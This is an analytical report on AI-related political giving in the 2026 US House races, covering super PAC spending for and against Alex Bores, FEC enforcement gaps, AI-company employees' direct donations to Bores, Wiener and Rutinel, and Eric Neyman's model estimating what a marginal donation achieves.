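DREAM NYC is a super PAC that supported Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. By the end of March it had raised $402,510, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Daniel Ziegler, who works at Anthropic, gave $290,000 of it. DREAM NYC (2026) reported in a filing on 11 June that it had spent $1,665,772 on the race so far that year, including $55,034 on a set of mailers.

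Transformer reports that ties between DREAM NYC and the Bores campaign raised a government accountability group's concerns about illegal coordination. The mailers clearly meet the payment and content parts of the test, since DREAM NYC paid for them and they supported Bores shortly before a primary. Only the conduct part is in doubt. A recent campaign aide would meet it by using private polling to decide which voters received the mailers, but friendships between staff or a donor who gave to both the campaign and the super PAC would not be enough.

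Transformer does not describe the ties, so outsiders have little basis for judging them. If the FEC found coordination, DREAM NYC would have made an illegal contribution, but Ziegler and the other donors would not have broken any rule simply by giving.

Scott Wiener, the primary sponsor of California's SB 53, faced a formal complaint during his race for Congress. Four days before the November election, Gilman (2026) reported in *Election Extra! Saikat Chakrabarti files illegal-coordination complaint about Scott Wiener PAC* that Chakrabarti, a former candidate for Congress, had accused Wiener's campaign of coordinating improperly with a PAC. The allegation was unproven, and the FEC had no power to investigate it at that point.

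### An enforcement agency without a quorum

The FEC has six seats and needs four votes to open an investigation or penalise anyone. The agency told a court in its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026) that it had lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025 and could not authorise its own defence in the lawsuit. Seats became vacant when President Trump dismissed a Democratic commissioner and Republican commissioners resigned. Only two commissioners remained by October 2026, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce*.

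Trump named two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, as FEC nominees in February 2026. A Senate committee approved them on a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December, and Greenwood thought confirmation likely (2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

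Their arrival would restore the quorum, but with only four members, two from each party, a single commissioner could block any case. They would also inherit more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to the five-year deadline for seeking civil penalties. Complaints about AI money would compete with these for the commission's attention. In one, the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, accuses two super PACs in the Leading the Future network of hiding how they spent their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*).

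The rules stayed in force after the FEC lost its quorum. FEC staff continued to publish reports and flag gifts that were too large. The Justice Department can prosecute deliberate violations without the FEC, and a new commission could still pursue a 2026 violation for several years. But without a quorum the FEC could not issue advisory opinions, so a donor with an unusual but possibly legal plan could not get an official answer before acting.

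### What three donors could do

Suppose that at the start of 2026 a citizen who is neither a contractor nor a covered associate has $7,000 and wants to help one House candidate. She can give it all before the primary, with $3,500 marked for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, but the campaign may not use the general election money to win the primary. If the candidate loses the primary, the campaign has 60 days to refund that money, unless she agrees to move it to another election, such as a future run. It cannot go towards debts from the primary, because she has already given the maximum for that election.

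In a district where one party always wins, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress. A donor with $7,000 to give may do better to give $3,500 to each of two candidates in different primaries. Both campaigns can spend the money before the primary, but the donor gets no refund if they lose.

The second donor has $50,000, and the same choice looks like this for her:

| Plan | Available for the primaries | Refunded if every candidate loses the primary |
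|---|---|---|
| $7,000 to each of seven candidates | $24,500 | $24,500 |
| $3,500 to each of fourteen candidates | $49,000 | Nothing |
| $50,000 to one super PAC | $50,000 | Nothing |

She could write a single cheque to a joint fundraising committee, which divides the money among several candidates, but each candidate's share would still count towards the usual limits. She could put the whole sum behind one candidate by giving it to the super PAC. Ziegler did this when he gave DREAM NYC its first $50,000, for a time its only funding. Bores's own campaign could have accepted no more than $7,000 from him.

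The third donor, who has $500,000, would need 71 candidates to give away $497,000 at the limit of $7,000 each, and far fewer have made AI safety a priority. She might instead give the maximum to ten candidates, $5,000 to each of two PACs and the remaining $420,000 to a super PAC. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley, gave $500,000 to Public First's super PAC operation.

A donor could also buy advertisements in her own name instead of giving to a super PAC, because the law does not limit an individual's independent spending either. But if she has also given the candidate $7,000, she may well hear about the campaign's strategy at a private dinner. If she uses what she heard to plan her advertisements, their cost may count as a contribution far above her limit.

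## Direct contributions to the authors of state AI laws

Three state legislators who had sponsored AI laws ran for the US House of Representatives in 2026. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado won seats in November. Alex Bores of New York lost the Democratic primary in June by about four percentage points. Employees of AI companies donated directly to all three campaigns, and many gave the legal maximum of $7,000. In Bores's race, super PACs spent far more than those employees could legally have given him.

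### The candidates and their laws

Bores, a former software engineer, represents part of Manhattan's East Side in the New York State Assembly. His RAISE Act covers companies that train the largest AI models. The version the legislature first passed required these companies to follow a written safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. It also barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as the death or serious injury of 100 people. Leading the Future, the main industry-aligned super PAC, opposed Bores's original proposal but accepted the modified version that became law, according to Newsday (2026). The law requires large developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks, meaning those that could injure more than 50 people.

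Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote two AI bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to test models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, saying it was too broad and might stifle innovation, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). The next year, Wiener introduced SB 53, which became law. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

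Rutinel was one of the state House sponsors of Colorado's 2024 AI Act. As enacted, the law required companies that build or use AI to help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan to take reasonable care that the system did not discriminate. It has no rules on biological weapons or loss of control. A donor who worries mainly about those dangers could therefore infer much less about Rutinel's votes in Congress from his law than about the other two candidates' votes from theirs.

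### The appeals of October 2025

Bores entered the race on 20 October 2025. That day Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, urged readers of online forums popular with AI safety researchers to give Bores up to $7,000 before the day was over. Campaigns often announce how much they raised on their first day, and a high figure helps a candidate win endorsements. Erik Bottcher, then also running for the seat, had raised $683,000 on his first day.

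If a donor gave $7,000, all of it counted toward the first-day total. Half was for the general election, and Bores's campaign would have to refund that half if he lost the primary.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A large first-day total impresses party leaders because they take it as a sign of wide support. It is weaker evidence of that if much of the money comes from one profession and from people who cannot vote in the district, and the campaign's filings will show where the money came from.

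Wiener announced his campaign two days after Bores. Neyman gave him $7,000 and told readers that a gift to Wiener that day was about 75 per cent as good as one to Bores on his launch day, mostly because Nancy Pelosi, who held the San Francisco seat, had not said whether she would retire. Neyman thought there was a 60 per cent chance she would. She announced her retirement in November, and he then appealed again to people who had been waiting for her decision.

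In December Neyman made a fourth appeal, again for Bores, based on filing deadlines. Campaigns report money received by 31 December early in the new year, but they don't report January donations until April. He estimated that this made giving in December almost twice as effective, because much of a donation's value lay in showing other people that the campaign was strong.

He also asked donors to use particular ActBlue links, which let the campaigns know the money came from people who cared about AI safety. ActBlue kept 4 per cent, or $280 of a $7,000 gift, and he offered to help large donors avoid the fee by bank transfer. In each appeal for a candidate, he warned that the gift would be public and might affect the donor's career.

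### What AI company employees gave

By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to campaigns, totaling more than $880,000, according to Transformer's analysis of FEC filings. Donors gave more than $12,500 on average, with a median of $6,500. Three people who gave to many campaigns accounted for about a third of the money. Jan Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team until May, had given more than $24,000.

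OpenAI employees had given a little over $300,000 in 162 donations, and many of the largest donors among them seemed to work on safety. These figures are not exact because they depend on the employer named in each filing. Transformer found that one person listed under OpenAI, with $17,500 in donations, had left for Anthropic in 2024.

Bores had received $186,000 of the Anthropic employees' money by then, and Wiener more than $110,000. Both totals kept growing. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, counted donations from January 2025 to June 2026:

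| | To Bores | To Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees | $254,000 from 45 people | About $200,000 from 34 people |
| OpenAI employees | $86,000 from 16 people | $93,000 from 17 people |

The OpenAI employees gave to a candidate whom their company's president, Greg Brockman, was spending money to defeat. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that such employees have skills that are hard to replace and presumably feel secure in their jobs. That may explain why they were willing to be named in a public filing as donors to the side Brockman opposed. Anthropic's employees faced no such conflict because their chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported the same side they did.

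Anthropic employees gave Rutinel almost as much as they gave Wiener. A later count on Transformer's tracker shows $191,863 for Rutinel, $202,199 for Wiener and $263,000 for Bores. The next-largest total was $63,000, for Mallory McMorrow, who ran for the Senate in Michigan. Employees also gave $28,600 to Abdul El-Sayed, her opponent in the Democratic primary, so they were not all following one list of candidates.

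Google's staff gave less, though Google is a far larger company. Transformer's tracker lists $80,151 from them to Wiener, $73,800 to Bores and $41,750 to Rutinel. One of Wiener's donors was Alex Turner, a safety researcher who had publicly resigned from Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. He told Mission Local that he gave partly because no federal law requires AI companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the government.

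Staff at AI safety organisations gave too, including people at Redwood Research, the Alignment Research Center and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. Transformer also found donors at Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder. Coefficient Giving as an institution has stayed out of election races involving AI, but its employees may give their own money.

The 45 Anthropic employees gave Bores $254,000, but he could not use all of it in his primary because each of them could give at most $3,500 towards it, or $157,500 in total. At least $96,500 was therefore for the general election, which he did not reach.

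### Why campaigns prefer hard money

Bores's campaign could decide how to spend a $3,500 primary contribution, such as by hiring an organiser, renting a hall or paying for another week of canvassing. A super PAC has to work independently of the campaign, so it must guess which message the candidate would want.

Outside groups sometimes guess badly. Brendan Steinhauser, who has worked for both campaigns and super PACs and now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Transformer that their mistakes can hurt the candidates they meant to help. He said candidates want their campaigns fully funded first and would then welcome a few million dollars of super PAC spending, provided it stays on message.

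A super PAC also needs its own managers, lawyers, pollsters and consultants, even though the campaign already employs people for the same jobs. An extra donation to an established campaign adds little to its staffing costs. Transformer reports that a significant part of super PAC money goes to high salaries, but gives no figure, and the share surely varies between groups.

Candidates' price advantage over super PACs is clearest in television advertising. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, federal law bars stations from charging a candidate more than their lowest rate for the same kind of slot. This limit doesn't apply to super PACs, which may pay several times as much late in a close race. A super PAC paying three times the candidate's rate would need $10,500 to buy the airtime that the campaign could get for $3,500.

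That discount was probably worth more to Rutinel than to Bores. Most viewers of a New York station cannot vote in Bores's district, which covers only part of Manhattan, so a campaign there has good reason to rely on mail, online advertising and canvassing, where candidates have no legal right to a lower price.

Contribution caps limit what hard money can achieve. One Anthropic researcher gave $790,000 to DREAM NYC, the pro-Bores super PAC, about three times what 45 of his colleagues together gave the campaign directly. Their donations would match his in value only if a dollar given to the campaign were worth about three given to the super PAC. Transformer suggests that frontier lab employees were giving enough hard money to help decide congressional races. That could be true of a close race with little other spending, but it is hard to believe of New York's 12th district, where outside groups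 spent more than $36 million.

The cap doesn't constrain most donors. Choosing between the campaign and a super PAC matters only to people who have already given the maximum or missed the primary.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The seat opened because Jerry Nadler, a Democrat first elected in 1992, decided to retire. The district covers upper and midtown Manhattan and is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic in the country, so the winner of the Democratic primary could expect to win in November.

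Eight candidates were on the ballot. On 9 February 2026, Nadler endorsed Micah Lasher, an Upper West Side state assemblyman who had once worked for him, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg also backed Lasher. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, and George Conway, a prominent critic of President Trump.

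The two leading candidates had similar positions on AI policy. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Bores differed mainly in giving the subject more weight. He published an eight-point plan for federal AI policy and called it "the national message, period" in an interview for Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*.

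Leading the Future had named Bores as its first target late in 2025, and its attack prompted others to spend money supporting him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, told Newsday he got involved as a direct result of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who want regulation. The Public First network, which Anthropic helps fund, became Bores's largest outside supporter.

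NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives totals for Public First, Leading the Future and the Bloomberg-backed super PAC. Adding Larsen's pledge, DREAM NYC's own filing and Mission Local's figure for Guardrails Alliance, a smaller safety-aligned group, gives this picture of the outside money:

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Public First network | For Bores | About $13 million |
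| Chris Larsen | For Bores | About $3.5 million pledged |
| DREAM NYC | For Bores | $1.7 million by 11 June |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | Nearly $300,000 |
| Leading the Future, through its affiliate Think Big | Against Bores | About $8 million |
| Super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million |

The pro-Bores rows add up to about $18.5 million, close to the published totals of around $18 million in City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) and $19 million in Rogelberg. The two sides spent almost the same amount once Bloomberg's $10 million is included. Rogelberg's headline figure of $27 million counts only the AI groups, which makes it look as though Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one.

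Opponents mainly attacked Bores over the money supporting him. Leading the Future, which spent millions against him, argued that he was the only candidate who was bought and paid for, because Anthropic and its investors were financing groups that supported him. His rivals made the same charge, and Schlossberg told him in a debate that he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, one of them in favor of regulating the powerful. He also faced questions about his former job at the data company Palantir, which he said he had left over its work on immigration enforcement. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

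A campaign cannot refuse this outside support, so Bores had to answer for millions of dollars he had not raised and could not direct. The gifts from AI company employees could have drawn the same criticism, but the $254,000 from Anthropic's staff was small compared with Public First's $13 million.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote to Bores's 35 per cent, according to City & State. Schlossberg took 11 per cent, Nina Schwalbe 7 per cent and Conway 6 per cent. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI companies that he would not be taking his cues from either of them. Bores told his supporters that he had not entered the race to make a point about AI, but that some very powerful people had decided to make an example of him.

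City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners. Rogelberg took nearly the opposite view, because Leading the Future had beaten one supporter of AI regulation but another had won the nomination. Brad Carson, the former congressman who runs Public First, had similarly told Newsday before the vote that Lasher was also very good on AI and that "We win either way."

Carson's remark complicates the case for giving to Bores. If Lasher would vote the same way on most AI bills, donors were supporting a member who would make AI his main cause over one who would only vote reliably. That difference is smaller than the one between Bores and an opponent of regulation, but it may still be large, because most members of Congress have little time for any one subject and rely on a few colleagues who know it well.

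Some of Bores's allies think the attack helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Calvin is on Bores's side of the policy dispute. Over the same months, Bores also became better known to voters and received more than $18 million in outside support, and either could account for much of his rise.

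### Wiener's and Rutinel's victories in November

In California, the top two primary candidates advance to the general election regardless of party, so Wiener faced another Democrat in November, San Francisco Supervisor Connie Chan. Pelosi endorsed Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). The second $3,500 of a $7,000 gift to Wiener therefore went toward a competitive general election, whereas in Manhattan the general election would have been a formality.

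*AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) reported that Public First's advocacy arm put another $3 million behind Wiener in October. That was about fifteen times what Anthropic's employees had given his campaign. Despite the word "gift" in the headline, the group could not legally give Wiener the money and had to spend it independently.

Chan had conceded by 4 November (Torrez and Seldon, 2026, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*). About 66 per cent of San Francisco's registered voters took part, and *Maps* (Waldron, 2026) shows that Wiener built up large margins in the parts of the city where many people voted. He also started with an advantage that Bores lacked, since he already represented the whole city in the state Senate.

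Rutinel defeated Gabe Evans, the one-term Republican incumbent in Colorado's 8th district (Associated Press, *Democrat Manny Rutinel wins election to U.S. House*, 2026). In *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026), Doerfler called the result another upset in the state's newest congressional district.

Because the seat changed parties, a gift to Rutinel also helped the Democrats in the contest for control of the House. Donors who favour Democrats on other grounds had reason to support him whatever they thought of Colorado's AI Act. This may partly explain why Anthropic's employees gave him nearly as much as they gave Wiener, though the filings don't record donors' motives.

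## Estimating what one more contribution to a candidate achieves

On the day Bores entered the race, Eric Neyman gave him only a 20 per cent chance of winning, but still told readers that giving him $7,000 was among the best donations he had come across. Neyman had calculated how much each extra dollar would raise Bores's chance of winning, and how much safer the world would be if Bores won. Few people who recommend political donations show their calculations in such detail, and most of the method works for other candidates too.

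### From dollars to a chance of winning

A contribution gains a candidate a few votes, which matter only if the candidate would otherwise lose very narrowly. Neyman therefore began by estimating the chance of a narrow loss in the Democratic primary.

His rough version assumed that the gap between the top two candidates was equally likely to be anything from zero to 30 percentage points, which gives a 1 in 30 chance of a gap under one point. Bores had two serious rivals at the time, so he had a two-thirds chance of finishing in the top two and, if he did, an even chance of losing. Multiplying the three chances gives 1 in 90, or 1.1 per cent. A statistical model built around his guesses for each candidate's vote share gave 1.45 per cent, and he used that. About 90,000 people usually vote in this primary, so 1,000 votes are slightly more than one point, and the chance of losing by fewer than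 1,000 votes was about 1.6 per cent.

Neyman assumed that in a typical congressional primary an extra $100 of advertising wins one vote. He tripled that cost for Manhattan, where advertising is expensive and he expected the campaigns to be well funded. At $300 each, 1,000 votes would cost $300,000. Spending that much would have had a 1.6 per cent chance of turning a loss into a win, so each percentage point of that chance would have cost about $190,000.

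Neyman then adjusted for timing, because early fundraising helps a candidate win endorsements. *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates* uses the same argument to recommend giving before the end of 2025. Political operatives told him that early money was worth two to four times as much as late money. He used a multiplier of 2 for the rest of 2025, because operatives have an incentive to hurry donors, and 2.5 for launch day.

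The last adjustment was for Leading the Future, a super PAC that might spend more against Bores if he raised more. Neyman thought it was 80 per cent likely to attack Bores anyway, and in that case would spend perhaps $300,000 more if Bores raised an extra $1 million on launch day. He also saw a 5 per cent chance that the extra $1 million would provoke a $2 million attack that would not otherwise have happened. He valued each super PAC dollar at a quarter of an early campaign dollar, so the expected damage was $85,000 per $1 million raised, or 8.5 per cent, which he rounded up to 10.

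| Cost of one percentage point | Launch day | Later in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| From votes alone | $190,000 | $190,000 |
| After counting the value of early money | $75,000 | $95,000 |
| After allowing for the super PAC | $85,000 | $105,000 |

Neyman's explanation of the timing adjustment uses $210,000 in one place where the calculation requires $190,000. The $190,000 becomes roughly $210,000 after the super PAC deduction, so he may have mixed up two versions of the calculation. The error does not affect his results.

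For any candidate, the general formula is:

**increase in chance of winning = (chance of losing by fewer than N votes ÷ N) × (gift ÷ cost per vote) × early-money multiplier × (1 − deduction for provoked spending)**

For $3,500 given to Bores on launch day, this is (1.6% ÷ 1,000) × (3,500 ÷ 300) × 2.5 × 0.9, or about 0.04 percentage points. The formula treats every narrow margin as equally likely, so it works only for sums that add far fewer than N votes. Neyman warned readers not to conclude that $8.5 million would have guaranteed a victory.

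Bores could not spend the second half of a $7,000 gift on the primary, but it still raised his fundraising total. Neyman thought the signal sent by a higher total made up 50 to 60 per cent of an early gift's value. With an 80 per cent chance of a refund, the second $3,500 cost the donor $700 on average. Neyman estimated the effect of the whole $7,000 at 0.07 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,400.

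### From a win to a safer world

Neyman then estimated how much a win would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. He multiplied four numbers:

- **5 per cent:** how much lower he thought the risk would be if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI instead of unwise ones.
- **10 per cent:** the share of those decisions that he attributed to Congress, with most of the rest belonging to the executive branch.
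- **2 per cent:** how much better Bores would make Congress on AI.
- **2:** a doubling, because perhaps half of Bores's influence would come from outside Congress, for example as a cabinet secretary.

The product is 0.02 per cent, or 1 in 5,000. Multiplying this by the 1 in 1,400 chance that $7,000 decides the race gives a reduction in existential risk of about 1 in 7 million. With some eight billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about 1,100 lives, at around $6 each. A price that low should make a donor suspicious, but even if Neyman was a hundred times too optimistic, the gift would still save a life for a little over $600.

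All four numbers are personal judgements, and the 2 per cent is probably the easiest to question. Congress has 535 voting members, so an average member accounts for less than 0.2 per cent. Neyman in effect assumed that Bores would matter as much on AI as about ten average members, because he thought Bores might be the only member to make AI safety his first priority and to know the subject well. But the estimate should include only Bores's advantage over Lasher, who also supported the RAISE Act. If Lasher does a quarter as much good on AI as Bores would have done, the 2 per cent falls to 1.5 per cent.

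The doubling also looks generous. Neyman gave Bores a 4 per cent chance of reaching the cabinet, 2 per cent of becoming a governor and 0.2 per cent of becoming president. For those jobs alone to double the value of a win, they would have to matter about 16 times as much as a House seat. Neyman also hoped that a win would encourage other legislators to write AI safety bills, which could account for some of the doubling.

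A reader of the October appeal doubted that electing Bores would help at all. Bores had described safety rules as good for innovation, and the reader feared that he would resist a ban on frontier AI development more firmly than an average Democrat. Someone who thinks that only a ban can prevent disaster might therefore replace the 2 per cent with zero or a negative number, though this worry doesn't apply if moderate rules are expected to help.

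### Why the estimate fell in April

By April 2026, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning to 30 per cent but thought a new donation would do much less than before (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*). He guessed that $3,500 would now bring in about five votes, down from about twelve, and raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points.

Part of the fall was due to timing. The last quarterly fundraising period before the primary had ended on 31 March, so new gifts could no longer show that the campaign was strong, and the 2.5 multiplier for launch day no longer applied. Bores and the outside groups had also raised more than Neyman expected, so further advertising would achieve less. He had also come to think slightly less of campaign spending in general, and together these two changes cut his estimate by another factor of 2.5. But the race had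 stayed close, which raised the estimate by a factor of 1.5.

These changes fit his new total. Multiplying the 1.6 per cent chance of a narrow loss by 1.5 gives 2.4 per cent. Five votes are 1/200 of 1,000, so they raise the candidate's chance of winning by 0.012 percentage points. The donation would therefore change who wins about 1 time in 8,000.

By then, Neyman also thought a win would be worth more than he had first estimated, though he gave no new number. Friends in Washington had told him that advisers were warning members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions because Leading the Future might attack them. He expected a Bores victory to make the super PAC look weak. By the same reasoning, a defeat could frighten other politicians. But the day after the primary, Axios saw no sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety.

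At five votes for $3,500, each vote cost $700. Neyman guessed that a volunteer who called voters or knocked on doors would win one vote every five to ten hours. He advised people who valued their time at less than $100 an hour to volunteer rather than donate if they had to choose.

### How much the inputs matter

*Epistemic spot check* reproduces the October model using ranges instead of single numbers for most inputs. It finds that the cost per vote matters most by far because its plausible values vary so widely, with the middle half of the range spanning a factor of ten. For gifts made in 2025 after launch day, it gives a 50 per cent interval of $36,000 to $380,000 per percentage point, while Neyman's figures imply about $49,000 to $210,000.

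The table below shows the cost of one percentage point from votes alone, without any bonus for early money or deduction for the super PAC:

| Cost per vote | 0.5% chance of losing by under 1,000 votes | 1.6% | 2.4% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $200,000 | $63,000 | $42,000 | $25,000 |
| $300 | $600,000 | $188,000 | $125,000 | $75,000 |
| $700 | $1.4 million | $438,000 | $292,000 | $175,000 |
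| $2,500 | $5 million | $1.6 million | $1 million | $625,000 |

Neyman's October inputs give $188,000 and his April inputs $292,000. The $2,500 row is for close general elections, where most voters have already chosen a party, and comes from a guess in the discussion of his October post. It is the more relevant row for a race like Rutinel's in November. The 4 per cent column is based on an estimate by Tom Smith, a volunteer for Bores, shortly before the primary that 250 votes were worth one percentage point.

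Past results give some support to Neyman's figures for how close the race could be. Smith reports that about 2 per cent of primaries for open House seats are decided by 100 votes or fewer, while Neyman's rough model implies only about a 0.4 per cent chance of that in Manhattan. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because many primaries have far fewer voters than Manhattan's, which makes tiny margins more common. But they give no reason to think Neyman exaggerated how close such races can be.

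A donor who waits for polls can learn more about how close the race is, but she loses the extra value of giving early. In this case, waiting a few days made little difference, because by Neyman's figures a gift made soon after launch day was only about 20 per cent less effective. He advised readers who felt unable to judge the case in one day to take longer.

### Objections to the numbers

Neyman admitted he had no good source for the cost per vote. He combined his own intuition with figures that experts mention casually, then checked the result with people he trusted. *Epistemic spot check* found an academic estimate of $145 per vote after 15 minutes of searching, but it came from general elections between 1990 and 2000. Randomised experiments on persuasion offer better evidence, though few measure what a whole campaign gains from an additional dollar.

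Smith tries to fill the gap with the 2026 Democratic Senate primary in Iowa. Zach Wahls led Josh Turek by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who won by about 25. Smith credits the spending with a swing of 75,000 votes, at about $130 per vote, and raises the estimate to $200 to allow for other events that may have helped Turek. Even $200 is probably too low as a general figure, because Smith chose a race in which opinion moved dramatically. Races in which $10 million changed nothing would give a much higher cost per vote.

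These estimates may also be biased because the people who make them usually like the candidate already. Neyman had met Bores, admired him and planned to give him the maximum. He was also choosing the best of many possible gifts, and the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to be too high. On the other hand, he published every step, asked for counterarguments and lowered his estimate in April while he was still asking for money. Smith's figures of about 25 votes per $3,500 on launch day and four near the end are close to Neyman's, once the early-money bonus is included. But Smith was a volunteer for the same campaign, so the agreement between their estimates is weak evidence that they are right.

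Donors with similar motives misjudged a race in 2022, when supporters of effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most useful ways to do good, gave an estimated $900,000 to Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate in Oregon. Flynn lost his primary by about 38 per cent to 19. In *Coming around to political donations*, a donor explains that they wanted to avoid repeating earlier mistakes and were reassured that voters had already elected Bores to office.

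The value of another contribution also depends on whether Bores needed more money. He began 2026 with $2 million in the bank, compared with $1.2 million for Lasher and $600,000 for Jack Schlossberg, according to Len's Political Notes' *Alex Bores New York 12* (2026). Smith nevertheless found the campaign short of cash. Its best volunteer lost an hour and a half a day because nobody had paid for parking near his home, and the campaign wouldn't pay for a graphic designer. Smith concludes that returns to extra money hardly diminish.

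These examples show that the campaign missed some cheap opportunities, but another $3,500 might not have gone to them, since a campaign with $2 million could already afford a parking space. Neyman thought returns had diminished a good deal by April, although he still ranked giving to Bores first and to Wiener second among the donations he knew of.

### Comparison with other AI safety gifts

In December 2025, Neyman estimated that a gift to Bores that month did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity. His example was the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on existential risk. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, his estimate was about 10 times.

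The gap between 25 and 10 comes from his view of what makes the future valuable. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 75 per cent, and the chance that the future then goes extremely well at 20 per cent, which multiply to a 15 per cent chance of an excellent future. Raising the first chance by one percentage point adds 0.2 points to that result, while raising the second by one point adds 0.75. He therefore gave a lot of credit to electing someone he considered competent and honest, who might make good decisions about AI even if there were no threat of a takeover.

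Even the lower figure is far above the multiple of 1.5 needed to make up for the lost tax deduction at a 32 per cent tax rate.

The comparison depends on how much good the charities do, which is at least as hard to estimate. In October Neyman had argued that wealthy funders already supported the best technical research. He also compared electing Bores with training people for careers in AI policy. He equated a certain win with $8.5 million, which would pay for about ten additional careers at $500,000 to $1 million each. He guessed that ten such careers were worth substantially less than Bores in Congress. A donor who thinks they are worth more should fund the training instead, even if she accepts every number in his election model.

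His sums also leave out harm to the donor's own career, which he weighed separately.

### What the defeat says about the forecast

Bores lost by about four percentage points. That is about 3,600 votes if 90,000 people voted, and more if turnout was higher. At Neyman's April price of $700 a vote, closing a gap of 3,600 votes would have taken about $2.5 million, or 720 more gifts of $3,500. At the same price, the $157,500 that Anthropic's employees could put towards the primary would have added about 225 votes.

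The defeat is weak evidence against the forecast, because Neyman had put its probability at 80 per cent in October and 70 per cent in April. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal from the last weeks of the race, reported level polls and a 41 per cent chance of winning on prediction markets. Suppose a donor had found Neyman's original 20 per cent chance of winning and a sceptic's 5 per cent equally believable. Since Neyman gave defeat a probability of 80 per cent and the sceptic gave it 95, the donor should now favour the sceptic by only 54 to 46.

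Bores's margin of defeat is more informative than the fact that he lost. He finished second, only four points behind, while the average gap between the top two in Neyman's rough model was 15 points. This supports Neyman's claim that the race could be close. The result is not a test of his estimated cost per vote, because nobody knows how Bores would have done with less money. It is also not a test of how much a win would be worth.

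Smith also argued before the vote that donors' money is no more decisive when a candidate wins comfortably than when he loses badly, but that people treat the win as proof that the donors were right. He predicted that if Bores lost by 2,000 votes or more, many people would feel cheated and stop listening to arguments about elections. Wiener's and Rutinel's victories likewise don't show that the gifts to them mattered.

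Neyman does not appear to have published a retrospective since the primary. He could still check one part of his estimate, the value of early money, which he expected to help largely by winning endorsements. Bores's fundraising did not win him Nadler's endorsement, but Neyman already thought in October that Nadler would probably back Lasher.

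## Evidence on whether campaign spending wins votes

Political scientists have tried since the 1970s to measure how much campaign spending it takes to win one more vote. Their estimates for American elections range from about $125 to more than $3,000. Neyman's estimate was $300 in October 2025 and $700 in April 2026. Most of the political science research covers general elections, while AI safety donors gave much of their money to candidates in primaries.

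### Why the biggest spender usually wins

Donors prefer candidates who already look likely to win, so a high win rate among top spenders is weak evidence that spending wins votes. A popular incumbent raises more than an unknown opponent and would usually have won anyway. People who think elections are for sale often point out that the highest spender wins 90 per cent of the time, but LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* notes that this statistic fits fewer and fewer competitive House districts.

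In early studies comparing spending with votes, challengers' spending seemed very effective, while incumbents' spending seemed useless or even harmful. This is probably because strong challengers attract both money and votes, while incumbents raise the most when they are at risk of losing. Jacobson wrote in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (1990) that the effect of spending on votes was still an open question because this problem had proven so hard to solve.

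### Comparing similar House races

*Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (Levitt, 1994) looked only at House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. A candidate's charm and competence change little between elections, so if she spends more in the rematch and her vote share hardly moves, the extra money probably did little. Levitt's estimates of the effect of challengers' spending were about a tenth of those in earlier studies.

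Rematches are not a random sample, since a losing candidate is more likely to run again if she expects to do better, and donors who expect the same may give her more. Two later studies used other methods. Thomas Stratmann compared elections within the same House district and adjusted for local advertising prices. Alan Gerber studied Senate races and used candidates' personal wealth to find differences in spending that did not come from popularity with donors.

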